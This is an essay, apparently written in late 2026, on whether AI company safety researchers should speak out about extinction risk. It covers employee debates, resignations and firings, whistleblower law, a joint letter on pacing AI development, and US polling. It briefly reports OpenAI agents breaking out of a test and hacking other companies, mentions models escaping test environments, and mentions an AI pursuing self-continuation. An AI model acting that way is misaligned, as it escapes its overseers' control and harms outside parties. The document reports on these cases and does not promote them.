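Ishual and Bagiński's main argument was that employees faced a coordination problem: they would keep settling for small improvements inside their own companies until it was common knowledge that many of them wanted an agreement to stop the race. They compared this to the stag hunt in game theory, where each hunter can catch a rabbit alone but it takes all of them to catch a stag. A hunter who doubts the others will go after a rabbit, even if every hunter would prefer the stag. They also feared that a silent employee would gradually adopt her employer's views, and that her silence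 gave cover to people who had joined for the money or because the work was fun.

Ishual wrote that a typical friend at one of these companies said calling for an international agreement would make him lose face with his colleagues and might get him fired. Ishual thought this made no sense, since someone who asks for a rule that binds every company is more loyal than someone who nags his own company to accept burdens its rivals don't have. The friend agreed with the logic but said that "the vibes are all wrong".

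The request for scepticism towards silent employees drew the angriest replies. One commenter called it an attempted threat. Ishual answered that withholding respect from people isn't a threat and that nobody should say anything they don't believe. Another commenter expected that people would feel pressed to overstate their views once the norm took hold. That would defeat the purpose, because officials learn little about what safety researchers believe if the researchers all have to say the same thing to keep their friends.

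### A public statement or an internal memo

Nanda refused the request. He thought a ban might be nice in theory but was politically unrealistic, and that governments would probably implement it badly. He also didn't think that making AI safe was so hard that every plan short of a ban must fail. He expected that speaking out would either go unnoticed and do no good, or annoy people at the company and reduce his influence there. He asked critics to consider that a silent employee might simply disagree with them.

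Nate Soares replied that many policymakers couldn't tell whether the AI race and its dangers were real, partly, he thought, because employees never said the world would be better off without the race. Nanda answered that Geoffrey Hinton was already saying such things, and that a few more safety researchers would make no difference while company heads stayed silent. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, called for everyone to stop. Even if half of all safety staff did, he argued, the other half would disagree, and officials would still see a divided field.

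Soares distinguished employees who say there is a lot of risk from those who say, "please shut everyone down including me". He said several elected officials had told him they noticed nobody was saying the second thing. This is his own report of private conversations, but it makes sense, because officials may doubt that people who warn of extinction and keep building AI mean what they say. He accepted that it might be hard to find 50 people willing to say this. He thought a dozen respected ones at a single company could still change which opinions its staff felt able to express, which might eventually make it easier for the head of the company to say the same.

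Nanda and Soares agreed on more than their opening positions suggested. Nanda supported trying to change a company's culture, but he recommended doing it through a widely shared internal memo, or posts in company-wide channels about the most frightening things current AI systems do. Soares agreed that for a researcher with little public profile, an earnest attempt to persuade colleagues was probably even better than a public statement. They also agreed that interviews can mislead people. Soares thought podcast listeners heard cheerful talk about research and none of the horror. Nanda admitted that someone who watched his recent podcast and assumed he was speaking his mind fully might come away with some wrong ideas. He considered this a real drawback, but one worth accepting.

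Soares and Nanda disagreed about what an employee should do if her company wouldn't let her correct that impression. Soares was asking only for a friendly remark, before or after the technical discussion, that the whole situation was ridiculous and stopping would be better. Nanda thought she would probably lose permission to give interviews, and that the company might fire her only if she kept giving them anyway. Soares thought losing permission over such a mild remark was reason enough to leave and tell the public why. He suspected that a company with such a rule was using its safety researchers to make the race look responsible.

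Nanda thought Soares was reading too much into a press policy. In a large company, press officers are employed to avoid embarrassment, while other people decide how to train a model or whether to release it. An employee might have real influence over those decisions even if the press office is timid. Soares agreed that a first warning could easily be bureaucratic habit, but he wanted the employee to challenge it so that senior managers would have to decide what the company's policy really was.

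Researchers could make public statements that officials notice and managers don't mind, but Nanda leaves these out when he describes a choice between useless statements and damaging ones. But he also worried that if safety researchers embarrassed the company, senior managers might come to see them all as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to any of them. He thought this had already happened to some extent. Whether speaking out is worth that risk depends on how much managers listen now, which is hard for people outside the company to judge.

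### What employees said when asked

Several employees answered the request in the comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI said, as he had many times before, that it seemed really bad to race to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone. He said he wished people could coordinate not to do it. Nanda called this obviously reasonable but much weaker than what the post had asked for, since even someone who opposes any government ban could agree with it.

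An Anthropic employee who works on making AI more capable called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and thought, with about 70% confidence, that stopping all progress in AI capabilities for a few decades would be better than carrying on. The employee regularly said such things inside Anthropic and didn't find that it hurt them socially, but expected other companies to be different.

Others opposed stopping. An OpenAI employee thought dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but called the chance of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades "tiny". The employee felt good about speeding up AI at OpenAI and opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and let computing power build up until the pause ended, but would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Another participant opposed a ban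 or pause but supported Gao's right to speak his mind, and wanted OpenAI to have a culture in which employees could. A third had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause but now thought it premature, because calling for a pause too early could use up political support needed later, when there would be better evidence of danger and AI systems might be able to help with the research.

Ishual and Bagiński got part of what they wanted, because outsiders could now read what some employees thought. The answers also support Nanda's warning that silence can hide disagreement. But the respondents were volunteers on a friendly forum, so their answers can't show what most employees believe.

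### Leaving in order to speak

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this would affect the company. He also said that Google had acted very responsibly. He was 75 and already one of the most famous people in the field, so he didn't need a promotion or help reaching journalists.

Kokotajlo took a bigger risk, and it changed the conduct of his company, OpenAI. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on its terms. The law would have given him little help.

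Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Coxon gave Sanders a statement to quote but probably didn't change his mind, since Sanders had already called for AI regulation.

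A person who has resigned is also harder to accuse of advertising. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and employees must stay six months before they own any of their stock. He could therefore say he had nothing to gain from a higher share price. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what companies would do as the pressure grew. His resignation is good evidence of what he believes, but much weaker evidence of whether Anthropic has cut corners.

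Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers at these companies "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He named nobody, but he had worked at two of the companies, and his account matches the softening that outside critics had suspected.

A researcher who resigns loses access to the company's models and to the colleagues she might have persuaded, and she can resign only once. Coxon's warning spread much further than most employees could expect theirs to. If researchers resigned every week, each would presumably get less attention.

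### Speaking and staying

The day after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Hubinger was responsible for the work he was describing. Because he was still doing that work, he could speak about the present in a way that Hinton no longer could.

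Soares had predicted in 2025 that a researcher could talk like this and keep working at Anthropic, since an employee there named Evan apparently already did. Similarly, Gao was still on OpenAI's technical staff in July 2026, when he publicly described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". These examples show that some employees can be blunt without losing their jobs. But both men were already well known for such views, and the companies might be less tolerant of a new employee.

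Other people at OpenAI did lose their jobs after raising concerns. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal is retaliation, and that other employees decide for themselves why the person was fired.

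In the autumn OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages with the outside researcher to disappear, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account. A week later OpenAI fired them in simultaneous meetings.

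The three had been arguing inside the company about new model designs that might be more capable but harder to understand. They feared that safety researchers would no longer be able to monitor a model's written reasoning, and they wanted companies to work together to preserve that ability.

The fired researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Korbak said the company told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had entered a manager's email account (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация*). She had been given access for a recruitment task and had asked the company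 to remove it afterwards. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the manager at once.

All three deny leaking anything about the new designs and say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI has not published the results of its investigation or said which rules they broke, so outsiders can't tell who is right. On either account, the dispute was about confidential information and contact with another safety researcher, and nobody claims that OpenAI fired them for telling a reporter that AI is dangerous. An employee who gives her opinion and no technical details takes a smaller risk than one who discusses unreleased designs with an outsider, even a well-meaning one.

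In an open letter on 8 October, the three warned that their dismissal could stop other employees from talking frankly about risk. That could happen even if OpenAI is telling the truth, because employees don't know exactly what the three did and can't be sure they haven't done the same. Nanda had predicted that companies would avoid firing people for speaking out, since that would create martyrs. The case did become national news within days, but OpenAI had evidently decided it could accept the publicity.

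### What the law protects

The constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect an American from being punished by a private employer for criticising it in the press, because it restrains only the government. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, said in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that these laws did not help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They also said that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

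Congress has still not passed a law to fill the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

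The bill would ban retaliation against current and former employees and contractors who disclose security vulnerabilities or violations at AI companies. A violation would include a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if no other law covered it. This would address much of the 2024 complaint. For example, it could protect an engineer who found that a model could escape its test environment and whose managers did nothing. But most of the arguments about low profiles concern general warnings, which the bill probably wouldn't cover. A researcher who tells a reporter that the AI race could kill everyone, for instance, is giving an opinion about a whole industry.

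The state laws in California and New York give employees some protection, but that protection may not last. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has quietly circulated a draft federal bill that would override most of the main AI laws in those states and Illinois. Unless Congress kept or replaced the whistleblower provisions, employees could end up with less protection than they have now.

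### More than a thousand signatures

Only 13 people signed "A Right to Warn", which asked companies for something they had reason to resist. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had far more signatories, and the companies liked it. Its signatories said there was a real risk that AI progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day it appeared, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) counted more than 1,200 a day later.

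Nanda doubted that even 50 employees would speak up to ask for everyone to stop. These signatories asked only for a way to slow down if that ever became necessary, so their letter does not refute him. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the drafting because people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come, and because the text did not spell out the full threat to human existence. The timing also helped, since a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident rattled even Sam Altman, who said that companies might have to pace development.

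A collective statement lowers the risk to each person who signs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would be willing to lose five researchers over a statement, but no more. If five people sign, it can dismiss them all, but if 200 sign and it picks five at random, each has a 2.5% chance of being dismissed. This is why someone with a high threshold in Granovetter's sense, who acts only after many others have, might sign a collective statement but never speak out alone. The first people to sign are still exposed unless the organisers hold back the statement until enough others have joined.

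Signing in large numbers does less to reduce the risk that worried Nanda, because managers could see 200 signatories as 200 troublemakers. That risk falls when the managers sign too. Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so an Anthropic employee who signed it was hardly defying her employer. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quotes Anthropic as "glad to see broad agreement", while Meta declined to comment.

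For the same reason, the letter is weak evidence of how companies treat dissent. There appear to be no reports that anyone suffered for signing it, but nobody would expect Anthropic to punish people for agreeing with Amodei. A letter that a company dislikes would be a better test. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI had earlier signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that both companies were then negotiating to take up an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Signing that letter took more nerve, although it concerned the military and not extinction.

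A signature on *Pacing the Frontier* also protects only the views in the text. Signatories could add comments in a personal capacity, and an early version of the site listed 76 comments beside 1,171 names. Gao wrote that humanity must slow the race in order to survive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who hoped that the new instruments would not become excessive. It also reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The comments solve part of the problem that Struckman and Kupiec found with the 2023 letter, but only for the people who wrote them. CNN still reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI down, which goes beyond what they asked for.

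John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later joined another AI company, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Ishual and Bagiński had also wanted employees to create common knowledge, but about a stronger claim. After July 2026, an official could be sure that many insiders wanted the option of slowing down, but still couldn't tell how many of them would use it now.

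Some company policies changed in the following months. Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees, and told its employees to share information with METR staff, except in categories such as model designs. OpenAI tried embedding researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, though METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. These arrangements give employees an approved outsider to talk to, which Korbak, Balesni and Wang say they had been looking for. There is no good evidence that the letter caused these changes, because the summer's security incidents had given both companies other reasons to make them.

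Wiblin thinks pressure from staff works because companies fear losing people they can't easily replace. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* he calls for more employees to object loudly, and sometimes to resign in public. His complaint about Anthropic's draft bill suggests that a friendly joint letter isn't enough. Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and a court in Washington accepted it. The government would have to show that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work, and the order would expire after 45 days. An Anthropic employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* and considers this bill too weak would have to criticise her own employer to say so, and having signed the letter alongside others wouldn't protect her.

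## What public familiarity has changed

In 2016, a researcher who told a stranger that AI might cause human extinction could expect the stranger to find the idea bizarre, and much of the case for a low profile rested on that reaction. Since then, the heads of AI companies have voiced the same fear, the US president has called it a hoax, and candidates for Congress have campaigned against the AI industry. An Anthropic employee who criticised her company's draft bill in late 2026 would at least not have to explain what AI risk is.

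How far public familiarity weakens the case for silence depends on how people have responded to the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. Someone can hear the idea without believing it, believe it without thinking it urgent, or think it urgent but still vote based on grocery prices. Pollsters get very different numbers for awareness, belief, urgency and voting priorities.

### Hearing the idea

Public familiarity means how many people have heard of the idea of AI risk. It is the hardest of these to measure, because there seems to be no repeated national poll on whether Americans have heard the argument that AI could kill everyone.

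The closest figures measure how often people use AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 US adults conducted in February and March. Only 16% said they had never used AI in the past month, and 22% said they had used it almost every day. But a person can use a chatbot daily without hearing about extinction risk, so these figures don't show how familiar the public is with that risk.

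Knowing AI well isn't consistently linked to fearing it either. MarketingProfs reports a YouGov poll from late 2024 in which 36% of adults were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in a Chapman University survey of Americans' fears from spring 2026, people who used AI a lot worried about it less. People who read about AI and people who merely use it may be different groups, which would explain both results.

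### Believing it

YouGov has the longest series, which asks how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It first asked a very large sample on 3 April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reports the late 2024 figure.

| Date | US adults asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
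| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

Chance and differences between samples could account for most of the three-point drop during 2023. The later drop of seven points is about twice the margin of error, so concern almost certainly fell. It then recovered, and later in 2025 YouGov found more people concerned than in March. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Unless moderates had moved sharply the other way, overall concern was well above its 2024 low.

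Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that people would lose interest if the predicted disasters didn't arrive. Interest apparently did fade for a year or so, but it came back.

A person can be concerned about something she thinks very unlikely. On 14 April 2023, eleven days after YouGov's first reading, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults with different questions. An estimated 72% worried little or not at all about AI. Only 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for the next 50 years. That month, a writer could cite YouGov to say that nearly half of Americans feared extinction, or Rethink Priorities to say that most were hardly worried.

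Poll results still vary widely with the wording of the question. In *The Argument*'s poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In a September poll, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". In October, 33% of respondents to an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll called the risk of extinction high when asked to rate several risks (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

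| Poll in 2026 | What people had to say | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *The Argument* (May and June) | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos (October) | The risk of extinction is high | 33% |
| The Express Tribune (September) | There is at least a moderate risk | about two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac (September) | They are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

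In polls, fewer people agree with stronger claims about AI risk. Among ten random Americans, a researcher could expect about seven to share some of her worry, but only about three to agree that extinction is likely or that the risk is high.

### Whether the 2023 statement changed minds

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People often describe it as the moment concern about AI risk became respectable.

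The statement doesn't seem to have made the public more afraid. YouGov found slightly less concern in November, after the statement, than in April, before it. A year later, concern was lower still. But April is an imperfect baseline. ChatGPT had been out for four months by then, and the open letter calling for a six-month pause had appeared 12 days earlier, so some of the rise in concern may have happened before YouGov first asked.

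In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, 70% agreed with the statement (cited in Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Nobody could have polled people on the statement before it existed, so we can't tell whether the famous signatures persuaded anyone. It is also easy to agree that a disaster deserves attention. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the statement.

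The statement may have mattered more to experts and officials. After May 2023, a junior researcher who mentioned extinction in a meeting could point out that the heads of three leading companies had signed a sentence about it. But one of Soares's readers met resistance to the word "extinction" in 2023, which suggests that the signatures didn't immediately make it acceptable everywhere.

Public concern rose later, in 2025 and 2026, while AI was becoming more capable and its failures were making the news. Quinnipiac University says recent warnings about rogue AI agents prompted the debate behind its September poll. None of these polls can separate the effect of the warnings from that of the events.

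### Ranking it as urgent

In *The Argument*'s poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but just 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI as important, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and named AI. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely therefore put two other issues ahead of AI, and most of the voters who named AI must have had some other reason.

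These voters may be inconsistent, they may think nobody can do anything about extinction, or they may not mean much by "likely". A researcher who tells them that AI could kill everyone is repeating something they already say they believe. They lack a reason to act on it, such as a specific decision an elected official is about to make.

People who worry about AI mostly worry about things other than extinction. In the October poll by ABC and its partners, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. Extinction got the smallest share of any risk that The Pulse of NH lists. Quinnipiac University found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

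Chapman's survey shows how quickly worry about AI in general has grown. In 2026, AI fears made the top ten for the first time. Corrupt officials came first, as they do every year, and another world war came second. AI "harming the political process" came third, and AI "hurting the economy" came seventh.

There is no long series of polls on how urgent people think extinction is. The 2025 Seismic poll and the ABC poll a year later used different questions, but extinction came last in both. The best repeated measure is Quinnipiac's broader question, asked several times, about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%.

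People did not become noticeably gloomier about their own lives between March and September 2026, despite serious hacking incidents and many warnings during that time.

### Voting on it

AI was a major campaign issue for the first time in the November 2026 elections. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision.

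That figure is hard to reconcile with the 6% in *The Argument*'s poll five months earlier, but the two questions were very different. Voters who have to choose two issues from all of politics will usually leave AI out, while voters who are asked about AI alone can call it a major factor without dropping another issue. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which people oppose for local reasons. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) says the backlash against data centres has less to do with abstract fears than with electric bills, and that AI still ranked low among the issues that decide votes.

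The election campaigns followed the bills. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio partly by using voters' unease about data centres. Nothing suggests that either won because voters feared extinction.

Groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent heavily on the midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets some of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, the industry network, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won.

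Leading the Future's success rate was 85% and Public First's was 59%, but many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and would have won without its help. Most of its candidates in riskier races lost. Its best-known victory came in a New York primary in June, where it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

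Both groups found that voters disliked being courted by the AI industry. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the industry's super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. According to HR NEWS, the two biggest networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races by late October.

A congressman who campaigned against data centres may not want to hear about superintelligence, but he has promised his voters that he will do something about AI, and he probably needs people who understand it.

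### The people who now say it

Much of the AI industry's leadership now talks openly about slowing down. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on its pace, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Eleven days after the essay was published, Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI, according to the Associated Press. In Britain, more than 100 politicians have signed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk.

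Some of the field's insiders have also changed course. Transformer reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose institute had long treated persuading the public as a distraction, turned to public outreach. In February 2026 they met with Bernie Sanders at the institute's offices in Berkeley.

The essay did not persuade everyone. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat. President Trump rejected the call for guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios. The Pulse of NH notes that he has called the warnings a "hoax", although he then met several technology leaders at the White House and said that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

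Trump's position is unpopular. Quinnipiac University found that 91% of Americans think it's important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But most people don't want to go as far as the bluntest researchers do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would like to slow AI development but not stop it, and only 30% in Quinnipiac's poll chose to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

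Company heads also make poor substitutes for independent researchers. In the same poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When an executive warns about his own product, listeners may reasonably wonder whether he is boasting about its power or asking for rules that will hurt his rivals. They have less reason to suspect this of an academic who owns no shares. Neel Nanda argued that a few more safety researchers would add nothing to what Geoffrey Hinton was already saying. That may be true for officials who trust Hinton, but the poll suggests that most people don't believe the most prominent new voices.

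### Whether AI risk has become partisan

As late as October 2025, AI did not divide Americans along party lines the way climate change does. Researchers surveyed 2,519 adults that month for the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue".

Liberals and conservatives have diverged on extinction risk, according to YouGov. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By September 2026, concern had risen by 19 points among liberals and fallen by one point among conservatives. In the ABC poll in October, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans said the risk of extinction was high.

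So far, conservatives are about as worried about AI as they were in 2023, and the gap between them and liberals exists because liberals have become much more worried. A researcher who talks to a conservative audience today should find roughly as many sympathetic listeners as three years ago. That could change quickly if more Republican politicians follow the president in calling the danger a hoax.

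80,000 Hours cites a Washington Post poll in which 51% of voters trusted neither party to handle AI, while 19% trusted the Democrats and 18% the Republicans. Even so, some Democrats read their victory in November as an instruction to go after the industry. Senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would have to plant new forests to supply paper for all the subpoenas.

How public remarks about AI risk affect a job applicant in Washington now depends more on which party runs the office. Earlier evidence suggested that partisan remarks could lose someone a post, but gave little sign that remarks about AI risk would. Now that the president has called the warnings a hoax, an official in his administration may hear "AI could kill everyone" as a criticism of the president, even if the applicant has never mentioned him. The same sentence might help her get an interview in a Democratic congressional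 office. No one seems to have measured either effect.

### How newcomers and experts respond

If nearly everyone has already heard the warning, one more researcher repeating it will change few minds. A small survey from March 2026 gives some idea of how much prior exposure matters.

Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, before the audience asked questions. In surveys before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys.

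Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most chose the same answer both times, and most of those who changed had heard less about the subject before.

| How much they had already heard | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
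| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Among the 15 newcomers, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. If each of the nine had been equally likely to move up or down, the probability of all nine moving up would have been 1 in 512, so chance is a poor explanation. The result for the experts is much weaker. Only two changed their estimates, and both lowered them, which would happen a quarter of the time if they had moved at random. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing.

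The newcomers also became noticeably more confident in their answers after about an hour. Whether that is good depends on whether Soares is right.

The survey has serious limits. People who spend an evening at an event with that title aren't typical, and they arrived with an average estimate far above the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. They may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even though their answers were anonymous. Nobody asked them again a month later, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, so he had an interest in the result. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems.

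Experts in machine learning may know little about AI safety. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience, most of them academics. He found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. A third were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem.

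The respondents who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts. But concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from one fellowship programme, and only about 10% of those he contacted replied. People with strong opinions about AI risk were probably more likely to reply.

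Still, the survey is encouraging for academics who fear their colleagues' disapproval. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. A researcher who raised the subject with such a group could expect an argument, but most would think it a proper subject to raise.

### How the career advice changed

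80,000 Hours, an influential adviser on AI policy throughout this period, listed advocacy in 2023 among six kinds of work that might help. It knew of few jobs in advocacy because there was not yet a large public movement to reduce AI risk, but it expected that to change. It warned that advocacy "can sometimes backfire", since some rhetoric alienates people or polarises opinion, and a misleading message can discredit fellow advocates. It advised readers to consult others and educate themselves deeply before "expounding" on the subject in public.

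By September 2026, 80,000 Hours had a guide to advocacy careers, which it rated "sometimes recommended" depending on personal fit. One expert told the organisation, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." The guide also cites a survey in which leaders in AI safety named advocacy the field's most under-resourced area relative to its importance.

The 2026 guide still warns that even one badly run meeting can limit other groups' access to a legislator, but it now also covers the costs of "excessive caution", which include downplaying how serious the problem is and missing opportunities. An 80,000 Hours guide to US government jobs lists ways that officials can accidentally do harm, such as tying AI safety to an ideological camp or giving the impression that the risks are under control or lower than they really are.

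People can cause that second harm by staying quiet. The advice of 2017 and 2018 described many ways newcomers could hurt the field by saying too much, while the newer guides also describe how saying too little can hurt it.

80,000 Hours still ranks government work higher, as simply "recommended", and says that moving from government into advocacy is easier than the reverse. It also warns applicants to the government or Congress that employers will scrutinise their social media, and suggests that they show detailed knowledge of AI in a professional tone. A student who followed this advice would publish a good deal and word it carefully.

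The guide's main example of successful advocacy is SB 53, a sequel to SB 1047, the California bill that divided Soares and his friend. After the veto of SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener and the groups behind it began again almost immediately. They limited the new bill to the largest companies and dropped a requirement for outside audits, and Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025. Soares's friend was right that a weaker bill could become law, but this doesn't tell us whether a bolder bill would have done more to warn the country, as Soares argued. His association with the two bills did not stop Wiener from winning election to Congress in November 2026, with help from Public First.

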